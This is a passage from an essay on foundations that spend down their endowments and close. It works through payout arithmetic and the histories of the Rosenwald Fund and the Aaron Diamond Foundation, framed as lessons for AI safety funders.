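# Foundations that spend down and close: what their record shows, and what it implies for AI safety funders

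## What a limited-life foundation is, and the arithmetic of spending down

A charitable foundation gives away money, usually from a fortune that one person or family donated. Most foundations hold that fortune as an endowment, a pool of investments whose returns help pay for grants and running costs. A perpetual foundation spends slowly enough to keep its endowment indefinitely. A limited-life foundation, also called a "sunset" or "spend-down" foundation, plans to spend all its assets and close, by a date or within a set period. Deliberately using up an endowment is called a spend-down.

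Perpetual foundations are the norm in the United States, but limited-life foundations have existed for about a century. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, thought perpetual endowments were a mistake, and the fund he created closed in 1948. The Gates Foundation, the world's largest private foundation, now plans to spend $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045, as Mikhail reported in *The philanthropy world weighs in on Bill Gates’ $200 billion bet* (2025).

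Both of these foundations have a chosen end date, which the donor or the board sets and can change. Funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, may instead have to plan around a forecast deadline, the date by which they expect an outside event, here the arrival of very capable AI. They can neither set that date nor know it for certain. The arithmetic of spending down is the same for both kinds of date.

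### The 5 percent rule

A foundation's payout rate is the share of its assets that it spends in a year. Before 1969, American foundations could set that rate as low as they liked. *Perpetuity or Bust*, a guide by Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, recounts how Congress reacted to perceived abuses by imposing a minimum of 6 percent in 1969, then lowered it to 5 percent in 1976. During the 1969 debate, Senator Gore proposed limiting every foundation to 25 years. The Senate rejected the proposal, and Congress has not seriously considered a compulsory lifespan since.

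The law requires a private foundation to make "qualifying distributions" each year of about 5 percent of the average market value of its net investment assets. According to Inside Philanthropy's *What do the Terms “Perpetuity” and “Spend Down” Mean?*, core operating expenses count as well as grants, so a foundation can comply while giving away somewhat less than 5 percent.

The law allows foundations to spend more than the minimum, yet many stay close to it, partly because a board that wants its endowment to keep its purchasing power forever can spend only what the investments earn above inflation. The studies that Mintz and Hagle review put that sustainable rate at about 5 percent. One of them, by DeMarche Associates, modelled hypothetical foundations from 1950 to 1998. After 19 years, the foundation paying out 5 percent was spending more each year than the one paying out 6 percent, because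 its endowment had grown larger. The comparison doesn't measure whether the money spent earlier did more good.

Habit explains some of the rest. Sato (2026), in *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?*, reported a median payout rate of 5 percent in each of the last five annual surveys by Candid, an organisation that collects data on nonprofits. One respondent said the foundation "sort of backed into" its rate when working out what the law required. Sato concludes that foundations treat the legal minimum as a maximum. That fits the middle of her sample better than the whole, since 142 of 288 independent foundations paid between 5 and 5.4 percent but 116 paid 5.5 percent or more, even with foundations that are spending down excluded. Only 8 percent of the foundations that Candid approached answered the survey.

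### How common limited life is, and why donors choose it

Ostrower (2009), in *Limited Life Foundations*, used data on 850 private foundations with staff from a 2003 survey by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and found that 70 of them, or 8 percent, planned to close. She cites two other surveys with similar shares: 9 percent of 697 foundations in a Foundation Center study published in 2004, and 10 percent of 435 in the early 1980s.

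The highest recent figure is 13 percent. It comes from the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), which covers 524 American family foundations and rests on answers from 2024; the 2015 and 2020 editions both found 9 percent. A 2025 survey by a membership body for foundations with few or no staff found 9 percent again, with an average of 13 years left to run, according to Exponent Philanthropy's *Should Your Foundation Exist Forever?*

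Many people in the field say that limited life is spreading. Mikhail says it is "becoming more popular" but gives no number. The Johnson Center, a university institute, runs a peer group for the heads of limited-life foundations. Its page *Limited-Life Philanthropy* infers the increase from headlines and says that broad research is "still fairly limited". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025) says that "hard numbers are difficult to come by". Ostrower looked for evidence of growth in 2009 and found none.

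The rise from 9 to 13 percent is therefore the main evidence that limited-life foundations are growing in number. That growth is plausible, but the evidence is weak and nobody has demonstrated it. For the earlier editions, researchers drew a stratified random sample from a national database. For the latest one, they invited the 6,000 largest eligible foundations in that database, added the center's own contacts and circulated a link in newsletters. The share of respondents founded in 2010 or later rose from 13 to 28 percent between the last two editions. Young foundations often have a living founder. A 2008 Foundation Center survey of nearly 1,100 family foundations, as summarised on Atlantic Philanthropies' website, found that those with a living founder were three times likelier to expect to spend down. A younger sample could therefore produce much of the increase by itself. The center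 did weight its results to match the national database, but a difference of four percentage points between two samples of about 520 is close to what chance can produce anyway. The Gates Foundation's 2025 announcement does not add to the count because, as Mintz and Hagle note, the foundation already planned to close 20 years after the deaths of Bill and Melinda Gates.

Donors often have more than one reason for closing a foundation. The most common in Ostrower's interviews was to protect donor intent, as donors feared that later trustees would depart from the founder's wishes for the money. Others argue that urgent problems, such as environmental damage, will cost more to fix if funders wait. Some want to see results in their own lifetime, or enjoy giving. Some distrust institutions and expect a permanent foundation to become a bureaucracy that exists mainly to preserve itself. Some have no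 heirs, or have children who do not want the job. The ranking depends on who is asked. For *A Date Certain*, Loh and Buteau (2017) interviewed the leaders of 11 foundations with closing dates between 2016 and 2026, and the hope of greater impact ranked first.

### The level-payment formula

Suppose a foundation wants to spend the same amount every year and have nothing left at the end. It makes each payment at the close of the year, and whatever it has not yet spent goes on earning a return. The payment that exactly empties the account is

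payment = A × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here A is the value of the assets on the first day, r is the annual rate of return as a decimal (0.05 for 5 percent), and n is the number of years, with one payment a year. The term (1 + r)^−n is the value today of a dollar due in n years. At 5 percent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents now. The formula follows from requiring that the payments, each discounted to its value today in this way, add up to A. As n grows, (1 + r)^−n shrinks towards zero and the payment falls towards A × r, the return alone, which is what a perpetual foundation can spend each year.

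The results below are for a foundation with $1 billion and a steady return of 5 percent. "Payment" means grants and running costs combined.

| Planned life | Payment each year | Total paid | Return needed to keep up the payment after an immediate 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | $50 million | No limit | 6.25% |
| 20 years | $80 million | $1.60 billion | 7.8% |
| 10 years | $130 million | $1.30 billion | 9.9% |
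| 5 years | $231 million | $1.15 billion | 13.6% |

In the five-year case, the $1 billion earns $50 million in the first year, the foundation pays out $231 million, and $819 million remains. The balance falls to $629 million, $429 million and $220 million over the next three years. In the fifth year, the remaining $220 million earns $11 million, and the foundation pays out the full $231 million.

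A foundation that spends down over 20 years can spend only 60 percent more each year than one that lasts forever, which is less than people tend to expect from a decision to give everything away. Most of the increase from shortening a foundation's life comes from the last few times the timetable is halved. With level annual spending, the foundation still holds about $620 million ten years into the 20-year plan.

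Discounted at 5 percent, all four plans are worth exactly $1 billion today, so the longer ones are no more generous even though they pay out more dollars in total. The choice between them depends on whether a dollar of grants now does more good than $1.05 of grants a year later. Donors have a reason to spend sooner if they think a problem is getting harder to solve or that richer philanthropists will come along later, and a reason to wait if they expect worse problems or better opportunities in future.

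The median foundation in Cambridge Associates' *2025 Foundation Annual Flash Statistics Report* (2026) earned 7.0 percent a year before inflation over the 20 years to the end of 2025, and 8.8 percent over the last ten. With inflation at 2.5 percent, the 20-year figure is a real return of about 4.4 percent. Assuming 5 percent is therefore slightly optimistic for a foundation that wants its payments to keep pace with prices, and cautious for one that does not. The assumption matters less for a foundation with a shorter life. Raising the assumed return from 5 to 7 percent increases the perpetual foundation's spending by 40 percent but the five-year foundation's by only about 6 percent, because the five-year foundation is mostly spending its original capital.

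### Losses, and the time to recover from them

Real returns vary from year to year, and a foundation with a short life has less chance to recover from a bad one. If a foundation loses 20 percent of its assets on the first day and spreads the loss evenly, its level payment falls by 20 percent whatever its planned life. To keep to its original payments instead, a foundation with 20 years left would need to earn 7.8 percent a year from then on, which is not far above what the median foundation has earned. With five years left, it would need 13.6 percent a year (see the last column of the table).

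Spending during a slump adds to a foundation's losses. If prices fall by a fifth just before the annual payment and recover completely just after it, an investor who holds throughout loses nothing. A foundation has to sell at the bottom to pay its grantees, so it misses the recovery on whatever it sold. That costs it $12.5 million on a payment of $50 million, and about $58 million on a payment of $231 million.

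The crash of 2008 put several limited-life foundations in this position, and Loh and Buteau describe two of them. AVI CHAI, a funder of Jewish education, kept up its annual spending and shortened n in the formula by moving its closing date from 2026 to 2019. The Andrea and Charles Bronfman Philanthropies lost more than 20 percent of its assets, and its founder restored A by putting in more money so that it could last as long as planned. A foundation with neither a flexible closing date nor a living donor has to cut the payment.

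The usual precaution is to move into safer investments as the end approaches. ClearWay Minnesota, a tobacco-prevention organisation with a 25-year life, recovered from two market downturns and later shifted towards bonds and treasuries because, its chief executive said, "we no longer have that ability to recover". Safer investments usually earn less, but the lower return reduces spending less when a foundation has fewer years left. If a foundation accepts a return of 2 percent instead of 5, the fixed amount it can spend each year falls by 24 percent if it has 20 years left, 14 percent if it has ten and 8 percent if it has five.

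### Promised money and paid money

The formula counts payments, which are cash leaving the account, but foundations often announce commitments, which are money promised to a grantee and often paid years later. A foundation that awards $100 million in five equal yearly instalments has committed $100 million at once and, after the first instalment, paid $20 million. The other $80 million is part of its grant tail, the total of promised grants not yet paid.

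The tail worsens the investment problem, because a market fall shrinks the foundation's assets but not what it has promised to pay. A foundation with $500 million in investments and a tail of $300 million has $200 million free for new grants and running costs. If its investments fall by 20 percent, it loses $100 million, which is half of that free money.

A foundation that makes multi-year grants must stop promising money well before it closes, and must hold assets that it can sell quickly, without a large loss, when instalments fall due. The Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave away $8 billion, planned to commit all its grant money by the end of 2016 and did not close until September 2020, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *In Their Own Words* (2021). By 2015 it had begun selling investments and moving towards an all-cash endowment. It still had real estate and businesses that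 it could not easily sell, and it arranged to give some of them to grantees in place of the money it had promised.

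## The Rosenwald Fund, 1917 to 1948

Julius Rosenwald became president of Sears, Roebuck, the Chicago mail-order company, in 1908. In 1917 he set up the Julius Rosenwald Fund and endowed it with Sears shares. For its first ten years the Fund was hard to tell apart from his private giving, according to Wooster's history *Should Foundations Live Forever?* (1998). Wooster openly favours limited-life foundations.

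Rosenwald then turned the Fund into a professional foundation. He hired Edwin Embree, a vice-president of the Rockefeller Foundation, to run it, and brought in trustees from outside his family. At the new board's first meeting, on 30 April 1928, Rosenwald announced another gift of shares, worth about $2 million, which raised the Fund's assets to $20 million and made it one of the ten largest foundations in the country. He also told the trustees to spend all its capital and income within 25 years of his death. Peter Ascoli, Rosenwald's grandson and biographer, describes the meeting in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*.

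Rosenwald required the Fund to close within 25 years of his death, so the deadline depended on how long he lived. He died in January 1932, which gave the trustees until January 1957. They closed the Fund in 1948.

### Rosenwald's case against perpetual endowments

Rosenwald defended the rule in the *Saturday Evening Post* in January 1929 and the *Atlantic Monthly* that May. He argued that needs change. Bryan Mullanphy had left money in St. Louis to help travellers stranded on their way west by covered wagon. After the railways came, there were no such travellers left to help, and the money sat unused because the terms of the gift allowed no other purpose. Another donor had left his Manhattan farm as a retirement home for sailors, and by 1929 the land was worth over $30 million, far more than retired sailors could need. Rosenwald concluded that donors can know the needs of their own time and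 reasonably guess those of their children's, but should not try to provide for anyone later.

He also thought later generations would not need the help. The *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929), a bulletin of the Jewish news agency JTA, printed long extracts from the *Post* article, in which he wrote that people in future would be as humane and able as his contemporaries. He thought storing up money for them implied a lack of confidence that he did not share. He also did not want the fortunes of his day to influence the nation's affairs 500 or 1,000 years later.

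His third argument came from his experience as a trustee of the University of Chicago, where he had found his colleagues unwilling to spend the capital of a $43 million endowment, even to buy books or help professors with their research. He expected trustees to become more cautious as they aged, and foundations to become bureaucracies. A fund that had to spend everything within a generation would close before that happened.

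Concern about present needs motivated all this. In a 1913 speech that Wooster quotes, Rosenwald had said that permanent endowments reduce the money available for immediate needs, and that those needs were too urgent to put off.

Rosenwald's practical advice was more moderate than his principles. In the *Atlantic* he proposed letting trustees spend, on top of income, up to 5 or 10 percent of capital in any one year. If they spent a tenth of the remaining capital every year, they would still have 7 percent of the original capital after 25 years, and if they spent a twentieth they would have 28 percent. So a foundation that followed this advice would still need a closing date.

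### Replies to Rosenwald

Rosenwald's examples are weaker evidence for closing foundations than they seem, because the charities he mocked had narrow purposes. In 1962 the historian Daniel Boorstin pointed out, in a passage that Wooster reprints, that the big modern foundations have such general purposes that they can never become obsolete. Boorstin thought this made them more dangerous, but it also weakens the argument that foundations should set a closing date because needs change. Trustees who are free to choose new purposes can respond to change without closing. Rosenwald himself proposed amending the law so that trustees could redirect obsolete charities.

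Uncertainty about future needs, which Rosenwald gave as a reason to spend now, can also be a reason to wait. If nobody can predict what the most serious problem will be in 30 years, a foundation that still has money then can choose with better information. Some donors of the 1920s tried to keep open the choice between spending and saving. When Simon Guggenheim endowed his foundation in 1925, he expected the trustees to live off the income but allowed them to spend the capital in an emergency.

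Rosenwald's best answer is his observation that trustees rarely spent capital even when they were free to. Many modern foundations stay close to the legal minimum payout, which is consistent with this, though some do so because they want to last.

Another reply is that later problems may be worse, which would undermine Rosenwald's premise that each generation can look after itself. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, wrote to Rosenwald that he was less certain that future generations would be as generous. The stock market crashed five months after the *Atlantic* article appeared. In the Depression that followed, need rose sharply while the fortunes that might have paid for relief shrank, so one of Rosenwald's assumptions failed within his lifetime. All five of his children still followed his principle, setting up foundations that each closed when its founder died.

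The remaining reply is that invested money grows. At 5 percent above inflation, a dollar becomes $3.39 in 25 years and about $131 in a century. Rosenwald treated money in an endowment as money withheld from people who needed it, but if future people matter as much as present ones, a donor who waits may be able to help many more people.

That is a good argument for saving but a poor one for perpetual foundations, because a foundation that spends its whole real return every year does not grow. To benefit from compounding, a donor has to spend very little for decades, then decide to stop saving and spend a great deal. Grants can also have returns. A child who learns to read earns more for the rest of her life, and a donor who waits gives up that return.

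Rosenwald persuaded few people to copy him. Wooster reports that George Vincent of the Rockefeller Foundation, Robert Brookings and the department-store owner Edward Filene all praised the idea, but none of them closed the institution he led or had founded. Maurice Falk, a Pittsburgh industrialist, did follow Rosenwald's example, and his foundation closed in 1965. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*, Rosenwald also influenced John M. Olin, whose foundation closed much later. One of Rosenwald's correspondents had predicted that no reasoning about usefulness would move the many donors who want an endowment mainly as a monument to themselves.

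### Building schools with other people's money

Rosenwald's best-known programme began before both the Fund and the closing rule. In 1911 he met Booker T. Washington, who headed the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama. Southern schools were segregated by law, and the white officials who controlled county budgets spent very little on Black pupils. Black Southerners born between 1880 and 1910 completed three fewer years of schooling than whites.

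Rosenwald agreed to pay part of the cost of new schools for Black children in rural areas. The first six opened near Tuskegee around 1913, and there were 716 by the end of the decade. When the building programme ended in 1932, there were nearly 5,000. Wooster's figure of 5,357 is higher because it includes teachers' homes and workshops.

A community could get a grant only if it raised at least as much itself and the local authorities cooperated. Wooster quotes a witness to a 1916 fundraising meeting in Boligee, Alabama, held after insects had ruined the cotton crop. According to the witness, an old man who had lived through slavery emptied his life's savings, $38, from a sack onto the table.

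By Wooster's figures, construction cost $28.4 million:

| Who paid | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State and local government | $18.1 million | 64% |
| Black residents | $4.7 million | 17% |
| Rosenwald and the Fund | $4.4 million | 15% |
| Other private donors | $1.2 million | 4% |

Every Rosenwald dollar thus came with about $5.45 from other people. Some of that money would have gone to Black schools anyway, so the ratio overstates how much the grants attracted. Matching also meant that Black families, who already paid taxes towards public schools, in effect paid a second time to get one for their own children.

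*The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (Aaronson and Mazumder, 2011), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the best account of how the grants worked and what they achieved. The Fund required modern building plans with proper light and ventilation, and it withheld the last payment until a school had desks and blackboards that met its standards. It preferred to pay for buildings and equipment because white school boards could divert cash to white schools much more easily than they could divert a schoolhouse. Once a school was open, state and county governments and local Black residents paid most of its costs, so the schools could stay open after the Fund left, provided that the counties kept paying.

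### What the schools did for their pupils

Aaronson and Mazumder used the index cards on which the Fund had recorded each project. They combined these with census samples from 1900 to 1930, which include more than 640,000 school-age children, and with the enlistment records of nearly a million men who joined the army during the Second World War.

For each child they estimated how much room the county's Rosenwald schools had during the seven years when the child was aged 7 to 13:

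exposure = average over those seven years of (45 × T / N)

T is the number of Rosenwald teachers in the county that year, N is the number of rural Black children aged 7 to 17, and 45 is a typical class size at the time. An exposure of 1 means every such child could have had a place in a Rosenwald school, and 0 means the county had no Rosenwald schools.

Counties with many Rosenwald schools may have differed from other counties in ways that also affected education. Aaronson and Mazumder therefore compared children within the same county, some too old to have used a new school and others young enough to attend one for years. They then compared the change for rural Black children with the changes for rural white children and urban Black children. A run of good harvests, for example, should have helped white farm children too, so subtracting the change for rural white children removes the harvests'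 effect.

| Outcome for rural Black people | Estimated effect of full exposure |
|---|---|
| School attendance, ages 7 to 17 | About 12 percentage points higher |
| Literacy, ages 15 to 22 | Almost 25 percentage points higher, relative to rural whites |
| Years of schooling, men | 1.2 years more |
| Some high school, men | 17 percentage points higher |
| Finished high school, men | 8 percentage points higher |
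| Army test score, men | 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher |
| Height, men | No effect |

The gap in army test scores between Black and white recruits was about 1.1 standard deviations, so full exposure to the schools would have closed between a fifth and two-fifths of it. The height result is a check on the method, because schooling does not make children taller. If men from counties with more Rosenwald schools had also been taller, some other advantage of those counties might have explained the rest of the results in the table.

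Few children had full exposure to the schools, which by the early 1930s had room for about 36 percent of rural Black children of school age. The average gain for men born in 1925 was therefore closer to half a year of schooling than to 1.2 years. Even so, Aaronson and Mazumder credit the programme with almost 40 percent of the narrowing in the South's racial schooling gap from men born just before 1910 to men born in 1925. Of the roughly 650,000 children in Rosenwald schools in 1932, only about 90,000 would otherwise have gone to no school, so better schools probably produced more of the gain than additional places did.

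The main weakness is that communities had to raise money to get a school, and those that did may already have cared more about education. Aaronson and Mazumder found that attendance in 1910 was similar in counties that later got schools and counties that did not. They also looked at the earliest schools, which Washington had placed in Alabama largely because he happened to live there, and compared counties on either side of the state border. Attendance rose by 5 percentage points more among Black children than among white children, but this estimate is not statistically significant. Among children aged 9 to 17, the gain was a statistically significant 7.6 points.

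Records that follow the same people from the 1920 census to the 1940 census point to smaller gains. Full exposure added 0.8 to 0.9 years of schooling for rural Black children born between 1910 and 1914, but only about 0.3 years for those born in the next five years, when other Black schools were improving too. Women in the older group were about 8 percentage points more likely to be working or looking for work in 1940. Neither the women nor the men became more likely to hold clerical, sales or skilled craft jobs, for which employers seldom considered Black applicants, however qualified.

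The schools seem to have had more effect on their pupils than on the counties that ran them. *Closing the gap?* (Carruthers and Wanamaker, 2013) matched the Rosenwald gifts to the records of local school districts. It found that the gifts raised spending on Black schools at the time but "yielded no lasting change" in several measures of school quality. This need not contradict the gains in the table, since budgets are a poor measure of what a solid building and a trained teacher do for a child. It does suggest that matching rules influenced school boards mainly while grants were still available.

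Aaronson and Mazumder also estimated that the programme returned 7 to 9 percent a year above inflation, comparing the pupils' extra earnings with all the costs, including teachers' pay and the wages pupils gave up by staying in school. American government bonds yielded about 5 percent above inflation between 1919 and 1932. On those figures, a donor who had kept the money in bonds to build schools later would have done less good, which counts against the argument for waiting while invested money grows. Their estimate depends on assumptions, chiefly that each extra year of schooling raised earnings by 5 or 7 percent.

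All of these results measure the effect of the school programme, not the effect of the end date. Rosenwald was paying for schools 15 years before he imposed the 25-year rule, and only the last four years of building came after it. A perpetual foundation equally willing to spend could have built the same schools. Crediting the rule with the results would require evidence that Rosenwald or his trustees spent faster because of it, and the studies do not test for that.

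### An endowment in one company's shares

The Fund was far less careful with its investments than with its grants. Ascoli writes in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund* (2007) that all its assets were in Sears shares. Aaronson and Mazumder, citing an account from 1934, put the proportion at two-thirds before the crash. On either figure, how much the Fund could spend depended heavily on one company's share price.

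The endowment at first doubled, from $20 million in 1928 to about $40 million just before the crash. The share price then fell 95 percent, from $190 in October 1929 to $10 in June 1932. At that price, the 200,000 shares the Fund had held in 1928 were worth about $2 million.

The Fund also still owed grants that Rosenwald had promised, and the trustees could pay them only by selling shares at the bottom of the market or finding money elsewhere. Rosenwald's own fortune came from Sears too, so the crash hit both him and the Fund. Embree cut a few staff posts, but Rosenwald thought this was too little and at one point suggested merging the Fund with two other foundations.

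After Rosenwald's death, Embree and Lessing Rosenwald, the eldest son, asked other foundations for help. A Carnegie foundation gave $200,000 towards school libraries and other projects. The Rockefeller foundations' lawyers refused a loan, then arranged for the General Education Board, a Rockefeller body that supported Black education, to provide more than $250,000, some of which the Fund had to repay.

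Together the two sources supplied about $450,000. To raise that much, the trustees would have had to sell about 2,400 shares at the peak price but 45,000 in June 1932, more than a fifth of the 1928 holding. Selling then would also have meant missing the recovery that began soon afterwards, so the outside money saved the Fund much more than its face value.

A wider spread of shares would have helped only a little in this crash. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 89 percent between its 1929 peak and July 1932, so an investor who held the whole index kept $11 of every $100, while the Fund kept about $5. Bonds or cash would have helped much more. If the trustees had sold everything for $20 million in 1928 and earned a steady 5 percent, they could have made equal payments of $1.6 million a year for 20 years, or $32 million in all. They could have had most of the benefit by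 setting aside the money they had already promised in safe assets and keeping the rest in Sears.

Not every project found another funder. The Fund had been paying for a pilot in which the US Public Health Service tested and treated Black residents of six Southern counties for syphilis. The Fund withdrew in 1932, when it was short of money and the Southern states could not take over the cost. That year, the Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study in one of those counties, Macon County, Alabama. Doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them until 1972. The doctors and officials who ran the study are responsible for that. But the pilot had identified many sick people, and when the Fund left, nobody was obliged to keep treating them. The schools were safer because county governments had agreed to run them before the Fund paid for the buildings.

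### Closing nine years early

The share price recovered enough for the Fund to continue for another 16 years. The Fund paid for libraries and teacher training, and it gave fellowships of around $1,000 to Black artists and scholars and to some white Southerners. One of these fellowships supported Ralph Ellison while he wrote *Invisible Man*.

Embree closed the Fund on 30 June 1948, almost nine years before the deadline. Ascoli attributes this to the Depression, which had badly damaged the Fund's finances. Embree and Julia Waxman, in the history of the Fund that Wooster quotes, put more weight on principle. They report that the trustees and officers were more convinced than ever that Rosenwald had been right, and that the Fund's short life had kept them from growing stale or worrying about conserving capital. Both accounts may be true. But the favourable verdict on the short life came from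 the people who had run the Fund, and they had no perpetual version to compare it with.

Sources also disagree about how much the Fund spent. JTA's *Julius Rosenwald Fund Ends June 30* (1948) reported $22.5 million by the closing date, of which more than $10 million went to Black education. Encyclopedias often give a figure of over $70 million. The lower figure is the credible one for the Fund itself, since its endowment never rose much above $40 million and then lost almost all its value. The higher figure probably includes Rosenwald's personal giving, which Wooster puts at $63 million, or reflects planned rather than actual spending. In the *Post* article, written nine months before the crash, Rosenwald described a programme to spend at least $75 million.

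## The Aaron Diamond Foundation: ten years of giving during the AIDS epidemic

Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, wanted his foundation to have a short life, as Rosenwald did. Rosenwald's trustees had agreed with his closing rule and finished early, but the directors Diamond left in charge planned to ignore his wishes. His widow, Irene, had to fight them for control. The foundation closed on schedule at the end of 1996 and is now best known for the AIDS research it funded.

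### A limit the directors meant to ignore

The Diamonds set up the foundation in 1955 but hardly used it for almost 30 years. They planned its giving in early 1984, according to *The Aaron Diamond Foundation*, a Duke University teaching case (Nash, 2006). They would give mainly in New York City, with 40 percent for medical research, 40 percent for the education of minority students and 20 percent for culture. Aaron decided that the foundation should spend everything within ten years of becoming active, because he wanted to achieve as much as possible in a short time.

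The couple's lawyer recorded these wishes in a letter written alongside Aaron's will. The foundation's statement of purpose let the directors spend as much capital as they chose but did not require them to close the foundation. Aaron died of a heart attack a few weeks later, aged 74. Unlike Rosenwald, who had almost four years to explain his rule to his trustees, he had little time to explain his wishes.

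Aaron Diamond's estate was worth nearly $380 million, with half to go to the foundation and half to a trust for Irene. The three executors of the estate were also trustees of her trust and directors of the foundation. That autumn the board hired Vincent McGee, an anti-war activist who had run other foundations, as a consultant. Directors who met him without Irene told him about the ten-year life and the three subjects, then added, "of course we're not going to pay attention to that". They expected to keep Irene happy at a distance while they ran a very big foundation.

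Money may explain part of this. Each executor was entitled to 2 percent of the estate, or about $7.6 million, and McGee said they also expected fees for serving as directors. A foundation that lasted would have paid those fees for longer. Nash's account of the dispute relies heavily on McGee and Irene Diamond and gives no reply from the directors, but it has some outside support. *Rebel with a Purse* (Bosworth, 2000), a magazine profile of Irene Diamond, reports that Margaret Mahoney of the Commonwealth Fund, another New York foundation, wrote in 1994 that management problems had put the time limit at risk.

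Irene wanted to avoid a long court battle, so she negotiated a settlement with the directors and forced another executor to resign. She also discovered that a manager in her husband's company had embezzled millions of dollars, and he went to prison. The fight cost her nearly $20 million of her own money in legal fees and payoffs, equal to about a tenth of the foundation's share of the estate.

The settlement came in May 1986. A new board decided directors would serve without pay and set 31 December 1996 as the closing date. Aaron had counted the ten years from the start of the foundation's work, not from his death, so the dispute did not shorten them, but it delayed most of the giving by about two years.

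### Spending to a schedule

The foundation granted $3.1 million in its 1986 financial year and $8.9 million in 1987. At the end of 1987 it had $124 million and nine years left. Assuming a 5 percent return, the level-payment formula gives $17.5 million a year for grants and running costs. In 1988 the foundation granted $18.6 million, which was 15 percent of its assets and three times the legal minimum. After a slow start, it was spending at about the rate it needed to finish on time.

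The foundation's investments suited a short life much better than Rosenwald's Sears shares had. At the end of 1987, two months after a stock market crash, it held about 70 percent of its assets in cash, government securities and other debt that it could sell quickly, and only 7 percent in shares. Most of the rest was property from Aaron Diamond's business, which was harder to sell.

At the level rate, the foundation would have granted at most about $170 million by the end of 1996. The actual total was $220 million across 700 projects, according to Bosworth, or more than $200 million, according to a column on the news site Noozhawk. The difference must have come from more money from the estate, better returns or both.

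### How AIDS became a priority

Aaron chose the ten-year limit in 1984, more than a year before the foundation made its first AIDS grants. The Noozhawk column links Irene's commitment to the plan with her sense of urgency about the epidemic. That urgency may have strengthened her resolve when the new board confirmed the limit in 1986, but it was not why the couple had chosen the limit. The epidemic did change what the foundation funded.

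Irene's early medical grants followed her own interests and went to research on heart disease, which had killed her husband, and on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. She also read about AIDS in the newspapers, and the board discussed it in July 1985. Late that year the foundation gave $150,000 each to researchers at New York University and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering cancer centre. Few people in the city were working on AIDS, so in 1986 the foundation made an exception to its New York rule and funded two scientists in Boston.

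Alfred Gellhorn, a former medical school dean who advised the foundation, persuaded the board to concentrate on AIDS. He argued that government and other donors already spent heavily on heart disease and cancer, while money for AIDS was scarce and New York was at the centre of the epidemic. By June 1987 the city had recorded more than 10,000 cases, nearly a third of the national total. Even so, only $1.1 million of the foundation's $2.8 million in medical research grants that year went to AIDS.

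### The request to lead a coalition

On 2 October 1987 Stephen Joseph, New York City's health commissioner, asked Irene Diamond to bring together ten to fifteen foundations to pay for an AIDS laboratory. Researchers there were short of secure facilities for handling the virus and had to send samples out of the city for complex tests. Joseph also wanted a new institution that would not belong to any of the rival medical schools.

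The city would provide space rent-free for 20 years and $3.4 million for renovations. Joseph estimated that donors would need to give another $5 million to $6 million over the first three or four years. He had been looking for donors for almost a year, but most foundations preferred to pay for prevention and treatment, and none would be the first to commit money.

The foundation had just over nine years left, and Irene thought a coalition would take several of those years to organise. On the way back to the office she told McGee, "If we do this, it will take forever!" She decided to pay for the laboratory alone. Bosworth reports that she also wanted to keep any other institution from controlling its science.

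Even without partners, the foundation took years to open the centre. Joseph made the original request in 1987, according to Nash, whose precise account of the meeting is more convincing than the 1988 date in *Our Legacy*, the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center's own history. The centre hired its scientific director, David Ho, in mid-1989, began construction in July 1990 and opened officially in April 1991. By then, more than a third of the time between Joseph's request and the foundation's closing date had passed. If a coalition had added three years, the centre would have opened less than three years before the foundation closed.

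That is a good reason for a limited-life foundation to avoid a coalition, but a centre with one main funder has to replace most of its income when that funder closes. Ten or fifteen funders would have been unlikely to leave all at once. The epidemic was another reason for haste besides the closing date, as AIDS killed 3,190 people in New York City in 1987. Irene, who was 77, disliked committees and bureaucracy anyway.

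Her choice of director was also risky. Ho, a virologist from the University of California, Los Angeles, was in his thirties and had little management experience. Most of her search committee wanted somebody better known.

### What the money bought

When the centre opened, the foundation had pledged it $8 million through 1993, Goodman reports in *New York Foundation Provides Facilities And Fellowships For AIDS Researchers*. It had also announced a $16 million research fellowship programme, which eventually grew to $21 million and covered drug abuse as well as AIDS. By then it was the leading private funder of AIDS research in the United States. In 1991 it gave the city's schools $450,000 for AIDS prevention, including free condoms for high school students, when nobody else would pay for it.

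The foundation spent about $50 million on AIDS. Noozhawk counts this as research spending, while Bosworth's figure of just over $51 million, or 23 percent of the foundation's grants, includes prevention.

The centre's best-known work was on combination therapy, which treats HIV with several drugs at once. HIV mutates quickly, so a single drug soon leaves behind variants that resist it, but a variant is much less likely to resist three drugs together. Ho combined older antiviral drugs with new ones called protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme the virus needs to mature. He gave the combination to patients in the first weeks of infection, which other doctors were not doing. *Time* magazine made him its Man of the Year for 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell steeply from that year on.

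The centre describes itself as "a major driving force" behind this change. The claim is fair, but the centre shares the credit with the pharmaceutical companies that developed the protease inhibitors and the researchers elsewhere who ran large trials of the combinations.

### Would the results have come later without the foundation?

McGee, who became the foundation's executive director, told Noozhawk that the research would have been delayed without large sums of money. Jane Silver, who ran Irene Diamond's later fund, said in Abramsky's *Give It Away* that some of the centre's discoveries might otherwise have taken longer or never happened. Both had worked for Irene Diamond, and the interviewer was a relative of hers. Philanthropy Roundtable says that the centre repeatedly outperformed government laboratories, but it offers no evidence for the comparison.

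McGee's case is strongest for the early years. The National Academies' *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991) reports that inflation reduced the purchasing power of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, in 1981 and 1982, and that it recovered only in 1984. Private money existed but was limited. Daley's *Founder of amfAR and Champion of AIDS Research Dies* recounts that a group of researchers founded the AIDS Medical Foundation in 1983. Late in the decade, a national directory listed 153 New York State foundations that emphasized medical research, but only ten of them focused on AIDS. Joseph's failure to find a lead donor also suggests that nobody else was about to build his laboratory.

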